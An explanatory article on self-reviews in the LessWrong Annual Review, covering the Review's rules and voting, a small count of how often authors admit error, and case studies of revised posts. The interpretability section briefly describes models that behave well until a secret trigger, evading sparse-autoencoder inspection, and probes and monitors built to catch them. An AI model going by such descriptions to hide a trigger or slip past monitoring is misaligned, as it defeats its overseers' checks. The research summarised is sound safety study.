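# Author Self-Reviews in the LessWrong Annual Review

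## How the LessWrong Annual Review works

In the LessWrong Annual Review, users of the internet forum LessWrong review posts that are one to two years old and vote on which ones proved most valuable. A review is a special comment, or a separate linked post, that evaluates the older post. A self-review is a review written by the post's author or one of its co-authors. Many of the posts concern AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, so the self-reviews are a public record of what alignment researchers later thought of their own arguments.

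LessWrong hosts essays and discussion on reasoning, AI and many other topics. Posting declined after about 2013, when the site's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, turned mainly to fiction and another prominent contributor, Scott Alexander, moved to his own blog. By 2015 the site had a fraction of its former activity, according to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion board. A full-time team relaunched LessWrong on new software in late 2017 and became an organisation called Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021.

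Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score is called karma. Users also accumulate karma, and those with more of it cast stronger votes. Posts on the Alignment Forum, a sister site for AI alignment research, also appear on LessWrong and enter the same Review. They have a separate karma score on the Alignment Forum, which is usually lower. For example, the announcement of the round for 2023 posts has 27 points there and 78 on LessWrong.

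### Why the team started it

Ray Arnold, a member of the LessWrong team who posts as Raemon, announced the first round on 21 November 2019 in *The LessWrong 2018 Review*. Each round is named after the year of the posts it reviews, which is why the 2018 Review began in late 2019. Raemon objected to how the site rewarded authors, which was through comments, karma and citations by other writers. Provocative posts often draw many more comments than rigorous ones, because a rigorous post has less in it to criticise and a serious criticism takes more effort or expertise. People also tended to forget posts that had left the front page, whatever their quality.

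Raemon's model was physics, where new ideas go into journals and those that prove important and true end up in textbooks. LessWrong had something like the journal stage but very little after it. Its highest distinction at the time was a "curated" section, which only required a post to make a good point. Raemon wanted a higher level, which posts would reach after scrutiny and, most likely, at least one rewrite. The team disagreed about how to organise the scrutiny. Raemon was most confident that it should apply to older posts, because after a year people can ask whether an exciting idea has become a useful tool.

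The first round also aimed to distinguish posts that readers believe are true from those whose hypotheses they only find exciting, since high karma can mean either. Raemon's original plan therefore had voters judge both whether a post was useful and whether it was "epistemically sound". Later rounds replaced these judgments with a single scale of importance, on which a negative vote can mean that a post is misleading, harmful or merely unimportant. A low ranking is thus weak evidence that a post was wrong. Any reasons people give for it are in the reviews.

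When the round for 2024 posts opened, the team gave finding errors as one of its first reasons for the Review. It said members should go back to the posts that had excited them, check whether they still made sense, and ask whether anyone could have caught the mistakes at the time. One commenter replied that the Review suits this purpose badly because it looks for the best posts, so nobody searches for popular ones that were false. The commenter said a real test would be an "anti-review" of posts that readers loved and that turned out to be worthless. A defender answered that removing the posts that did well in the Review from those with high karma already produces that list. This method identifies posts that fell from favour, but it doesn't show what, if anything, was wrong with them.

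### From nomination to final vote

According to LessWrong's list of announcements, every round since the first has opened in the first five days of December. The seventh round, for 2024 posts, opened on 1 December 2025, and the team published the results on 7 February 2026. On the same schedule, the round for 2025 posts should open at the start of December 2026.

The 2024 round kept the previous year's rules, which Raemon (2024) set out in *The 2023 LessWrong Review*. Preliminary voting lasts two weeks, discussion lasts four, and final voting lasts two. Anyone may write a review, but only people whose accounts were created before the year under review may vote.

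In the preliminary phase, voters go through the year's posts and mark those they think important. To help them, a page lists the posts they have read, commented on or voted on. Voters can also add writing that first appeared elsewhere, such as research papers. A post needs two positive votes to advance.

Reviewers write their reviews during the month of discussion. The team suggests that they address what the post added, how it changed their thinking or actions, whether its claims are accurate, whether it contains a testable subclaim, and what work should follow. The team wants information more than verdicts. For example, naming a specific misunderstanding the post has caused helps voters more than calling the post overrated.

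Under the rules, a post with no reviews by the end of the month drops out, though one user in the 2024 round complained of finding an unreviewed post on the final ballot. Another user pointed out that a critic who writes the first review of a bad post helps to put it on the ballot, and suggested that critical reviews should not count towards the threshold.

The final vote decides the ranking. The interface makes voters at least skim the reviews before they settle on a score, and the moderators treat the outcome as a strong indicator but keep some editorial discretion. The top 50 posts enter the Best of LessWrong collection. The team also printed books for the first three rounds. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (2023), by Oliver Habryka of the LessWrong team, explains that they stopped because each set took four to five months of staff time and lost money once that time was counted. Since December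 2024, any review with at least 10 karma appears beside the post in the collection, so well-received objections remain visible.

### The arithmetic of a ballot

Voters choose among three main strengths: 1 for a good post, 4 for a quite important one and 9 for a crucial piece of intellectual progress. Each voter has 500 points, and a vote of strength n uses n(n + 1)/2 of them. So a 1 takes 1 point, a 4 takes 10 and a 9 takes 45. The system is called "quadratic voting" because the points used grow roughly with the square of the strength.

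Suppose a voter gives a 9 to six posts, a 4 to twenty and a 1 to thirty. The ballot uses 6 × 45 + 20 × 10 + 30 × 1 = 500 points, which is the whole budget. Raising one of the 4s to a 9 would take another 35 points, as many as thirty-five 1s. A voter who used only 9s could give eleven of them. If a ballot goes over budget, the software shrinks the whole ballot in proportion. With four more 9s, the example ballot would total 680 points, and if the software multiplies each vote by 500/680, each 9 would count as about 6.6.

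Some users' votes also count more than others'. In earlier rounds, votes from users with at least 1,000 karma counted three times as much as other votes. Raemon replaced that threshold with a smoother scale in the round for 2023 posts. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (2025) explains that the software multiplies each review vote by the weight of that user's strong vote in ordinary karma voting. Users reach a multiplier of about 6 fairly quickly, most long-standing members have 8 or 9, and a few have as much as 14. A vote of 9 adds 126 to a post's total if the voter's multiplier is 14, and 54 if it is 6. The 2024 round used the same weights. One user objected in that round that 500 points is more than a casual reader can sensibly use, which gives even more influence to the people who read most.

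### Where authors come in

In the first announcement, authors' main role was to respond to nominations and reviews. They could withdraw a nominated post, or leave it in and warn that they would have no time to revise it. Raemon encouraged those who stayed in to say where they disagreed with their reviewers and, ideally, to update the post where they agreed. An author who preferred to keep an old post as a record of past beliefs could add a link to newer work instead. Raemon did not suggest that authors write reviews of their own.

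That invitation came eighteen days later, still within the first round. On 9 December 2019, Ben Pace's *The Review Phase* listed kinds of review that would help voters, including testimony from the author. One of Pace's sample sentences was an admission of error, "I actually changed my mind and think this is useful but wrong". Pace hoped that users would review their own posts with about a year and a half of hindsight, and planned to do so for every nominated post of his own.

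A year later, in *The LessWrong 2019 Review* (2020), Habryka emphasized that authors would find out which of their posts had mattered and could then correct minor errors and polish the prose. A reader asked whether the first round had led anyone to rewrite anything, and was told that at least three people had substantially rewritten posts, two of them members of the LessWrong team. By the end of that December, self-reviews were familiar enough for Pace to remark in *Review Voting Thread* that they often have a different flavour from other reviews.

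The term "self-review" entered the official instructions in the following round. In *2020 Review* (2021), Vaniver, writing for the team, told authors that a self-review was a good way to join the conversation and gave them three things to consider: what they had hoped the post would accomplish, what had been hard or easy about writing it, and what they would have done differently. An author could answer all three without saying whether the post was right. One commenter reported reviewing all of their own posts that still lacked a review. A single review is enough to put a post on the final ballot, so authors can put their own posts there by reviewing them.

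The LessWrong team continued to encourage self-reviews in the following rounds. One user was puzzled to win a prize for a review of a 2021 post because they hadn't reviewed anyone else's work, and learned in the comments on *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase* that the prize was for a self-review. When Habryka announced the next round, someone asked whether authors could review their own posts and was told that the team encouraged it. Self-reviews won 10 of the 19 prizes in that round's first batch, which appears under the review-phase instalment of *The LessWrong 2022 Review*.

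By the round for 2023 posts, the site was also writing to authors directly. One short-story author described being told that the story was a finalist and being encouraged to write a self-review, with sample prompts that included "Do you still endorse this?" and a question about further work. Another author's self-review from the same round answers questions about what the author has learned since, whether they have changed their mind, and what they would change in the post, with encouragement to make those changes. These prompts include explicit questions about what Vaniver's had left optional. This matters when comparing self-reviews from different years, because "I still endorse this post" may be a spontaneous judgement in 2020 and the answer to a form in 2025.

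### How many posts and people

Most posts never reach the stage at which anyone asks the author about them. LessWrong users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024, and voters nominated 671 of them (13.9%). Only 196 (4.1% of the year's posts) ended with at least one review and a positive vote total, and 50 (1.0%) were chosen for the collection. Ninety-four people wrote reviews and 363 voted. Of the voters, 135 cast at least six votes, which earned them an icon on the home page.

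The previous year was similar. Of 6,264 posts from 2023, voters nominated 662 (10.6%), 209 (3.3%) ended with a review and a positive vote total, and 50 (0.8%) entered the collection. One hundred people wrote reviews and 408 voted. The number of posts fell by 23% between the two years, while the number of nominations hardly changed.

For earlier rounds, *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (2024) supplies comparable counts.

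| Year of posts | Posts written | Nominated | Share nominated | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,703 | 75 | 4.4% | 59 |
| 2021 | 4,506 | 452 | 10.0% | 238 |
| 2022 | 5,330 | 579 | 10.9% | 333 |
| 2023 | 6,264 | 662 | 10.6% | 408 |
| 2024 | 4,826 | 671 | 13.9% | 363 |

Nominations have risen since the first round partly because the definition of a nomination changed. In 2019 a nomination was a written comment by a user with at least 1,000 karma, and the 75 posts are those that received two. From the round for 2020 posts onwards, users could nominate a post with a click. The 579 posts listed for 2022 include many with a single vote; 363 had the two votes needed to advance.

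Pace's *2018 Review* reports that 59 of 430 eligible voters took part in the first round and that 39 people wrote 120 reviews. Later rounds have been larger, but about a hundred reviewers still have to cover several hundred nominated posts. In each of the last two rounds, more than two thirds of the nominated posts did not get both a review and a positive vote total.

The posts that attract self-reviews are therefore an unusual sample. Users usually nominate a post because they remember it a year later and think well of it, though they sometimes nominate one they think is bad because they want a retrospective on it. The other 86% of posts from 2024 may contain more or fewer errors, but their authors had no nomination to prompt them to check.

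## How often self-reviews admit error: a count

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often self-reviews admit error. The nearest figure dates from January 2020, late in the first round, when a commenter working from the site's data reported that 32 people had written 82 reviews. Of these, 24 (29%) were self-reviews, written by 18 authors. The commenter didn't report what those authors concluded. The figures below come from a new, small count that anyone can repeat.

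### Finding the self-reviews

The main sample is the 101 reviews on *Reviews (All Years)*, an Alignment Forum page that lists reviews from every round, with the most upvoted first. The page shows only the opening of each review, usually a paragraph or two, and omits the reviewers' names.

In 22 of the openings, the reviewer clearly wrote the post. Some say so directly ("I am the author"), and others mention writing the post or wish they had put something differently. The prize list in *The LessWrong 2022 Review* names the winners and marks which reviews were self-reviews, which confirms six of the 22. Without that list, it would be easy to mistake the review of *Simulators*, an influential post about language models, for a defence by a sympathetic reader.

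Another eight are probably self-reviews. In one, the reviewer calls the post "still largely up-to-date" and then describes their own year of work on its mathematical framework. In another, the reviewer still endorses a classification of AI risks and considers what to add to it. A close colleague could have written either review, but the author is much more likely to have done so.

The count is 30 self-reviews, or 30% of the listing, which is close to the share reported in the first round. It excludes seven other openings that might come from either authors or readers.

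Nine of the 22 clear self-reviews mention a fault in the post, and none of the eight probable ones does. Counting only the clear cases would exaggerate how often authors find fault with their posts, because writing "I got this wrong" identifies the reviewer as the author, while "this point is still important" could come from anyone.

### Four codes

Each self-review received one of four codes, based on its opening:

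- **Endorsement:** the author stands by the post, or describes its influence, without naming a fault.
- **Change of wording or emphasis:** the author would explain or frame the post differently, or now thinks it less useful, but does not identify a substantive error.
- **Partial correction:** the author admits a false claim, failed forecast or broken argument and keeps the central claim.
- **Withdrawal:** the author gives up the central claim or the main argument for it.

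| Code | Example | Self-reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | "I continue to endorse the contents of this post" | 21 | 70.0% |
| Change of wording or emphasis | "I don't think it communicated the key insights well" | 7 | 23.3% |
| Partial correction | "a bunch of little things that I got wrong or explained poorly" | 2 | 6.7% |
| Withdrawal | None in the sample | 0 | 0.0% |

The closest thing to a withdrawal is in one of the seven openings where it is unclear whether the reviewer wrote the post. The reviewer is glad that the post exists but now considers it "not fit for purpose", because people in a long discussion, which the reviewer joined, had understood its main term in different ways. The uncertainty about authorship makes little difference to the overall rate. If all seven were self-reviews, three of the 37 reviews in the sample (8.1%) would admit substantive error, including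 this one. Among the 22 clear cases, two do (9.1%).

The small number of cases matters more. A Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion from a small sample. For an observed proportion p in a sample of n, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 2/30 and n = 30, this comes to 0.116 ± 0.097, or between 1.8% and 21.3%. The same formula gives a range of 0% to 11.4% for withdrawals. Finding none in 30 is compatible with a true rate of one in ten.

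One of the two partial corrections could also have been coded either way. In a self-review of a set of AI forecasts, the author reports that AI mastered the board game Diplomacy sooner than expected, and lists this among some "minor updates". It counts here because a missed date is a failed forecast. A more lenient coder would have left it out and found one admission in 30.

### One year of LessWrong reviews

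The Alignment Forum listing favours reviews that readers liked, and readers may prefer either confident authors or contrite ones. We can check for this bias with LessWrong's own listing for posts from 2022, which covers every subject and has the openings of about 190 reviews. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* reports 227 reviews in that round, so the listing includes most of them and votes have much less influence on the sample.

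The same rules identify 37 self-reviews in this listing, 32 of them clear and five probable. Twenty-one are endorsements (56.8%), 12 change the wording or emphasis (32.4%), four are partial corrections (10.8%) and none is a withdrawal. The 95% interval for the rate of substantive error, 4.3% to 24.7%, overlaps most of the Alignment Forum range.

Two of the four partial corrections concern AI, and two concern other subjects. Outside AI, one author had misidentified the oldest known example of knitting, and another had attributed a change in weight to the wrong food. Both AI corrections concern how fast computer chips were improving and stem from the same choice of measure, so the four corrections cover three separate mistakes.

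Thirteen of the 37 self-reviews also appear in the Alignment Forum sample and make up 43% of its 30 entries, so the "all years" listing draws heavily on a single round. All four partial corrections are among the other 24 self-reviews. If admitting error were unrelated to votes and subject, this would happen about 16% of the time, so it is only weak evidence that highly voted reviews of alignment posts contain fewer admissions.

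The two samples overlap and together contain 54 distinct self-reviews. Six of them (11.1%) admit a substantive error, with an interval from 5.2% to 22.2%. None withdraws the central claim, so the upper limit for withdrawals is 6.6%.

### Looser definitions of error

These rates depend heavily on what counts as an error. Authors often change the content of a claim without calling the old version wrong. One author had argued that the typical AI catastrophe involves an AI getting root access to its datacenter, meaning full control of the computers there. In the self-review, the author wished the post had said "either escaping from the datacenter or getting root access to it". This could be a better phrasing of the same idea, or an admission that the original claim left out part of the danger.

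The classification of two self-reviews of posts about the brain depends on the author's wording. Both replace a division between "neocortex" and "subcortex" with one between a "learning subsystem" and a "steering subsystem", and move the boundary between the two parts. One counts as a partial correction because it presents this as the first of several things the author got wrong or explained poorly, and the other counts as a change of wording because it presents this as new terminology.

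The table below shows counts for both samples under three definitions of admitted error. The middle definition adds cases where the author changes or qualifies the substance of a claim without calling it a mistake. The broadest includes every fault, even poor explanation or disappointing influence.

| What counts as an error | Alignment Forum, all years (30) | LessWrong, posts from 2022 (37) |
|---|---|---|
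| False claim, failed forecast or broken argument | 2 (6.7%; 1.8–21.3%) | 4 (10.8%; 4.3–24.7%) |
| Also changes of substance not called mistakes | 4 (13.3%; 5.3–29.7%) | 6 (16.2%; 7.7–31.1%) |
| Any fault at all | 9 (30.0%; 16.7–47.9%) | 16 (43.2%; 28.7–59.1%) |

In both samples, the rate under the broadest definition is about four times the rate under the strictest. In the 2022 round, about 40% of authors found fault with their own posts, but only about 10% admitted a substantive error. Most of the difference comes from authors who wish they had written more clearly or reached more people.

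### What the openings leave out

Authors tend to begin with an overall verdict and put the details further down, so reading only the opening can miss an admission that comes later. Since the rest of a review is unlikely to retract an admission made in the opening, the strict rates above are best read as minimums.

Three of the Alignment Forum self-reviews, checked in full, show how much the opening of a self-review can leave out. One is about *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a 2019 post on whether AI systems with many different goals would all tend to acquire power. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of sequential decisions.) The author begins by saying they are still excited about the post a year later, so the opening alone reads as an endorsement. Further down, the author says that the original claim was too general and rested partly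 on a misinterpreted result, which makes the full self-review a partial correction.

Another is the self-review of causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of what happens inside a neural network. The author opens by calling the work a solid contribution but later regrets having pursued that kind of explanation at all. This moves the review from endorsement to a change of emphasis, because the author still defends the method but has changed their view of the work's importance.

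The last of the three kept its code, though another reader might have disagreed. *Towards a New Impact Measure* (TurnTrout, 2018) proposed a way to limit how much an AI system disrupts its surroundings. TurnTrout is the username of Alex Turner, the researcher who also wrote the post on seeking power. In the self-review, Turner regrets "pedagogical mistakes" and restates the argument, so it counts as a change of wording. Another reviewer of the post described the self-review as negative, but that reviewer was judging whether the post belonged in a collection of the year's best, and a post can fail that test without containing a false claim.

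With the full readings included, the Alignment Forum sample has three partial corrections in 30 reviews (10.0%, interval 3.5% to 25.6%), and the combined sample has seven in 54 (13.0%, interval 6.4% to 24.4%). Two of the three full readings changed a code, so reading all 54 in full would probably raise the number of admissions further, but three reviews are too few to estimate by how much.

Some authors also reassess their posts after the Review has ended. In May 2023, TurnTrout added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* that calls the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", a far harsher judgment than the one in the self-review. A 2022 post about OpenAI has a similar note, added in March 2026, in which the author says that many of the post's claims no longer hold and that they have abandoned many of its opinions.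 Counting that note as an admission would raise the 2022 figure from four to five in 37 (13.5%). The count excludes it because the author wrote it two years after the round ended, and because some of the claims may have been true when the post was written.

The Review's timing also limits the count, because much of what authors predicted has yet to happen when they write their self-reviews. An endorsement may therefore mean only that nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, the forecaster who missed the date for Diplomacy also says it is "too early to tell" whether a prediction about AI-powered propaganda is failing.

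The intervals are also too narrow, because they were calculated as if the reviews were a random sample and independent of each other, but some authors wrote several. The researcher who posts as Vika won prizes for two self-reviews in the 2022 round alone, and both are in each sample. An author who readily admits mistakes, or never does, can therefore shift the result more than once. Only one coder classified the reviews, so there is no measure of how often two would agree.

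### Authors who stayed silent

A count of self-reviews leaves out authors who didn't write one. To show how many are missing among the most valued posts, the table below covers the top 20 posts in the 2022 round's preliminary vote, as *The LessWrong 2022 Review* listed them on 22 December 2023. It shows whether LessWrong's listing contains an identifiable self-review for each post and where the post finished in the final vote.

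| Post, in order of preliminary vote | Self-review | Final place |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities | None found | 1 |
| MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy | None found | 2 |
| Simulators | Endorsement | 15 |
| Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer | None found | 3 |
| Reward is not the optimization target | Change of wording | 5 |
| Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects | None found | 6 |
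| You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring | None found | 9 |
| Epistemic Legibility | None found | 16 |
| Let's think about slowing down AI | None found | 4 |
| It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World | None found | 7 |
| Staring into the abyss as a core life skill | None found | 8 |
| Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case | None found | 18 |
| Sazen | None found | 11 |
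| Losing the root for the tree | None found | 25 |
| The shard theory of human values | None found | 49 |
| Limerence Messes Up Your Rationality Real Bad, Yo | None found | 46 |
| Models Don't "Get Reward" | None found | 39 |
| Toni Kurz and the Insanity of Climbing Mountains | Endorsement | 36 |
| Butterfly Ideas | None found | 33 |
| On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge | None found | 14 |

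Three of the 20 posts (15%) have an identifiable self-review, and none of the three admits a substantive error in its opening. One or two more self-reviews may exist among the openings whose author can't be identified. All 20 posts finished in the top 50, so lacking an identifiable self-review did not keep any of them out of the Best of LessWrong collection.

*Voting Results for the 2022 Review* lists 168 posts that received at least one review. The 37 self-reviews cover about 22% of them, so the count doesn't include the author's later opinion for the other 131.

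Authors who have lost confidence in a post may avoid reviewing it because admitting a mistake in public is unpleasant, or because they have moved on to other work. They can leave the post unreviewed and let it drop out. Authors who are proud of a post have an incentive to review it. In one self-review from 2022, the author explains that they wrote it because nobody else had reviewed the post, and then praises the post's craftsmanship. A reviewer in the same round noted that a writer named Guzey had substantially retracted a post about sleep a year after publishing it, but the listing has no identifiable self-review from Guzey. If such cases are common, self-reviews make authors look more satisfied with their posts than they are.

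But satisfied authors may be silent too. An author who has found a mistake has more to tell readers than one who still agrees with the whole post. The prize criteria in *The LessWrong 2022 Review* add to this difference because they reward new information and ways to improve a post. If a post is popular, its author can also expect other people to review it, and so doesn't need to write a review to keep it in the running. If satisfaction is the usual reason for silence, the rate of admissions in self-reviews is higher than it would be in a survey of all authors.

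The rate of admitted error depends heavily on the 131 authors who did not write self-reviews. If all 168 authors had written one, and a share r of those 131 had admitted a substantive error, the rate for the round would be (4 + 131r)/168. That is 6.3% if r is 5%, and 25.8% if r is 30%. With no assumption about r, the rate could be anywhere from 2.4% to 80.4%. Asking a random sample of the 131 whether they still believe their posts would narrow that range much more than reading every existing self-review in full.

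## What authors correct while keeping their main claim

When authors admit a substantive error in a self-review, it is usually in something smaller than the post's central claim, such as a date, an anatomical label or a side argument. The authors in this section reviewed their posts in more detail than most, so their self-reviews show which kinds of claims people revise but not how often.

### Dated forecasts

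In 2021 the user 1a3orn wrote *EfficientZero*, an explanation of the AI system of the same name, which learns Atari games by trial and error. The system stood out because it needed very little practice. On the Atari 100k benchmark, a system gets 100,000 steps of play in each of 26 games, or about two hours per game. 1a3orn reported that EfficientZero's median score was 116% of human performance, while the best earlier system had reached about 41%. The abstract of *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, which introduced the system, gives a slightly lower median of 109.0%.

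1a3orn ended with three expectations. Other systems would learn even more efficiently, with a gain of at least 25% after about six months and at least 100% after about 24 months. Within one to four years, research would shift from single games to systems that learn many tasks. Reinforcement learning, the method of learning from rewards, still had room for large gains without any major new idea.

A little over a year later, 1a3orn graded all three predictions. The first was wrong because EfficientZero still held the record. The 100% gain wasn't due yet, but the 25% gain was late. 1a3orn hadn't specified in the post whether a gain in efficiency meant the same score from less play or a higher score from the same play, but this hardly mattered because the record was unbroken.

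1a3orn marked the second expectation correct, but said it had been an easy prediction and that good evidence would require a full literature review. 1a3orn's main example was DreamerV3, a newer system that did well on Atari and could also obtain a diamond in Minecraft. 1a3orn called the verdict on the third expectation "inevitably subjective" and thought the evidence still supported the original view.

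The first two results may be connected. 1a3orn had argued that progress on Atari must soon slow, because EfficientZero was already about 500 times as efficient as a well-known system from 2015. Another 500-fold gain would reduce two hours of practice to about 14 seconds, hardly enough to discover a game's rules. If researchers moved on to harder tasks sooner than 1a3orn expected, fewer of them would have tried to beat the Atari record. The first forecast could then have failed partly because the second came true, and its failure would be weak evidence against the third.

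Readers found other faults in the post. 1a3orn had expected a quick gain from replacing EfficientZero's main innovation with a related technique called contrastive learning. A commenter who had worked on the research that innovation came from replied that their own Atari tests gave no reason to expect this gain, and 1a3orn added a note dropping the prediction. Another reader objected to the post's account of how an agent picks its best action. 1a3orn agreed that the account fails where the best strategy involves chance, but left the sentence in place. In the self-review, 1a3orn graded only the post's closing expectations and mentioned neither point.

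Daniel Kokotajlo got the date for the board game Diplomacy wrong in his forecasts for the years up to 2026. This is the same kind of error as 1a3orn's 25%, and both authors found their mistakes without a critic.

### The prospects of a research method

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks. In 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that this work was unlikely to do much for AI safety and that too many junior researchers were doing it. A reply, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, takes his thesis to be that interpretability brings no noticeable safety benefit "in the vast majority of worlds".

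Charbel-Raphaël Segerie opens a self-review from the round for 2023 posts by saying that some of the post's claims are now incorrect. Segerie then grades the post section by section on a five-step scale from "correct" (over 90% confidence) to "basically wrong" (under 10%). Of roughly 35 grades, about 20 are right or probably right, 11 are unsure, and four are wrong or probably wrong.

Three of those four concern harm. Segerie had warned that successful interpretability could help developers build more powerful AI, and that useful results might be too dangerous to publish. By the time of the self-review, interpretability had done little to make AI more capable, and Segerie thought that even a useful method probably wouldn't do much more. The fourth was a complaint that interpretability assumes the AI isn't working against its user. Segerie now thinks this complaint may be mistaken for roughly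 human-level AI, but still doubts that the methods would keep working for long against a superintelligence.

Segerie also became more optimistic about what interpretability can achieve, mainly because of sparse autoencoders. These are additional networks that break down a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Some researchers hoped to list all of a model's features and check that none was dangerous. Segerie had doubted this was feasible, partly because friends had tried the underlying idea without success. Segerie now admits having been "too confident".

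Segerie keeps several objections in the self-review. The autoencoders captured only about 65% of the variation in a model's activity, and researchers had not applied them to the largest models. The autoencoders could also miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. Segerie argues that if a model behaves well until it sees a secret trigger, an autoencoder trained on data without that trigger will not reveal a feature for deception.

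Segerie's self-review is ambiguous about the post's central claim, that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, they can probably do it better without. Segerie still calls the claim "basically right" and could not name an interpretability technique that outperformed older methods on a realistic task, but grades the claim "unsure", which on Segerie's scale means a probability between 30% and 70%. Segerie also cites a report of sparse autoencoders beating other ways of steering a model on a practical task, while allowing that it may be a toy example. The self-review is still a partial correction, because Segerie stands by the post's advice about research priorities.

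It's also unclear how much of the original post Segerie fully believed. It began with a warning that its claims were deliberately too strong, to provoke discussion of specific points, so some of the later corrections may remove an exaggeration without reflecting a change in Segerie's views. Segerie's surprise about sparse autoencoders is better evidence of a real change, since they explain what they had expected and why.

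About two years after the self-review, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team would put less effort into fully explaining neural networks and more into safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely had proved difficult. On this point, Segerie's original scepticism has held up better than the correction.

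The same announcement supports another point in the self-review, where Segerie had come to see better control of models as a possible benefit of interpretability. Segerie was very surprised when Anthropic found that simple probes of a model's internal activity could catch models with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, but still wanted to know whether the probes would work on a model that nobody had trained to be harmful. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

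### Quantities

*Improving the Welfare of AIs* (Greenblatt, 2023) proposed steps that would take few resources and that a developer could take in case its AI systems have experiences that matter morally. The most important was to try to communicate with the systems about their preferences. Greenblatt suggested that a project trying to do the most good might devote between 0.1% and 5% of its resources to AI welfare, and thought 1% should cover some version of these steps.

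In the self-review, Greenblatt prefers spending 0.2% of a project's budget on welfare instead of 1%. For a project with a budget of $1 billion, that would reduce welfare spending from $10 million to $2 million. Greenblatt is now more pessimistic and believes powerful AI will arrive sooner, and so expects AI safety to get a smaller share of resources than before. Money for welfare might then come at the expense of safety.

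This is a fivefold cut, but it's hard to call the old figure an error, because the new one is within the original range and the post had already warned that the resources might do far more good elsewhere. Greenblatt applied much the same reasoning to a gloomier forecast. The 1% was a recommendation, so no later event could have shown it was wrong. The post had also questioned whether a percentage was a sensible unit, and described the plan as one to four days' work by an amateur in the field.

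Greenblatt also became more enthusiastic about making deals with AI systems. A developer might pay a system to reveal that its goals differ from what people intended, or promise to compensate it later if it causes no trouble. Greenblatt counts such deals as both safety and welfare measures, so the lower percentage may understate how much they would now spend on treating AI systems well.

### Scientific detail

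Steven Byrnes came to neuroscience by working on how to make brain-like AI safe. His 2020 post *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* discusses an experiment in which Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge sprayed extremely salty water into rats' mouths each time a lever appeared. The rats learned to hate the lever. The experimenters then injected them with chemicals that cause a craving for salt, and the rats went straight to the lever and gnawed at it. They had never been short of salt before and had never enjoyed the spray, so past rewards can't explain the change.

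Byrnes proposed that one part of the brain learns about the world while an older part issues rewards. When the body lacks salt, the older part rewards thoughts of salt. To do so it must somehow detect them, and Byrnes offered three hypotheses about how:

1. The neocortex directly outputs a prediction of each sensation, including taste.
2. The neocortex learns to signal thoughts of salt because it gets a reward for doing so.
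3. A separate module, probably in the amygdala, learns which patterns of activity come before a salty taste and recognises them when the rat only imagines it.

Byrnes preferred the third. In the self-review about a year later, they still considered the post "correct in spirit" and kept this preference, but listed six points to correct or add.

Byrnes revised the module's location twice without changing its function. Six months after publication, he added a note saying that "amygdala" should perhaps have been "medial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum". In the self-review, he moved the module again, to a circuit that includes the anterior insula.

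Byrnes also undid an earlier correction. The first explanation was that a salt-deprived rat finds the thought of salt rewarding. Commenters pointed out that this didn't quite work, so Byrnes changed it to make the reward depend on how quickly the expectation of salt was growing. Under that version, the rat gained reward by turning a vague idea into a plan and lost reward by dropping it.

In the self-review, Byrnes decided that this was probably wrong for the experiment too, though right in other contexts. Nibbling the lever had never produced any salt water, so it made little sense as part of a plan to get some. Byrnes suggested instead that the brain had encouraged whatever the rat was attending to, often the lever, when it expected something good.

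Byrnes also found his argument against the second hypothesis less compelling. He had rejected that hypothesis because the neocortex could learn to cheat by sending the salt signal whenever the body needed salt, but he points out in the self-review that the signal's recipient could learn from being fooled. The second and third hypotheses also seemed less different to him than before.

The last point was an addition about other experiments Byrnes had since learned of, in which rats had to discover by experience what they wanted. These apparently contradicted the result with the lever. In the self-review, Byrnes called this a "fun topic" for a future post. That post appeared in 2024 as *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, and Byrnes put a note at the top of the 2020 post telling people to read the new one instead. In the note, Byrnes writes that the old post contains some truth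 and "lots of mistakes and confusions", which is much harsher than the "little things" mentioned in the self-review.

Byrnes similarly corrects *My computational framework for the brain*, another post from 2020. The previous section coded self-reviews by their openings, so it counted this one, which begins with new terminology, as a change of wording. Further down, Byrnes says of every use of the word "reward" in the post that "it's safe to assume I described it wrong in at least some respect", and calls a central diagram misleading. The full self-review is therefore a partial correction, which adds one to the earlier count.

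Byrnes has kept the new terminology. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, which he last revised in January 2026, the "learning subsystem" makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the amygdala and cerebellum as well as the cortex.

Byrnes could correct so many details because his main idea didn't depend on them. A theory in which the brain rewards certain thoughts can still hold if the insula does what he had attributed to the amygdala. Specialists have also studied these brain regions for decades, so an author who keeps reading will find evidence against particular statements. Most conceptual writing about future AI has no comparable literature to check it against.

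### Wording and tone

In 2022 Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI employee, wrote *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. The post labels common beliefs about the company as correct or incorrect. It labels as incorrect the belief that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers had left for Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Hilton's evidence was that, of the seven people on the main alignment team at the time of the split in late 2020, four still worked at OpenAI and none worked at Anthropic.

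In the December 2023 self-review, Hilton described this passage as the main regret. Hilton had wanted to show that OpenAI still had the capacity for alignment research, but now thought the post should have done so without mentioning Anthropic, because it could not do justice to the subject. Hilton also noted that people had found the post more defensive than intended.

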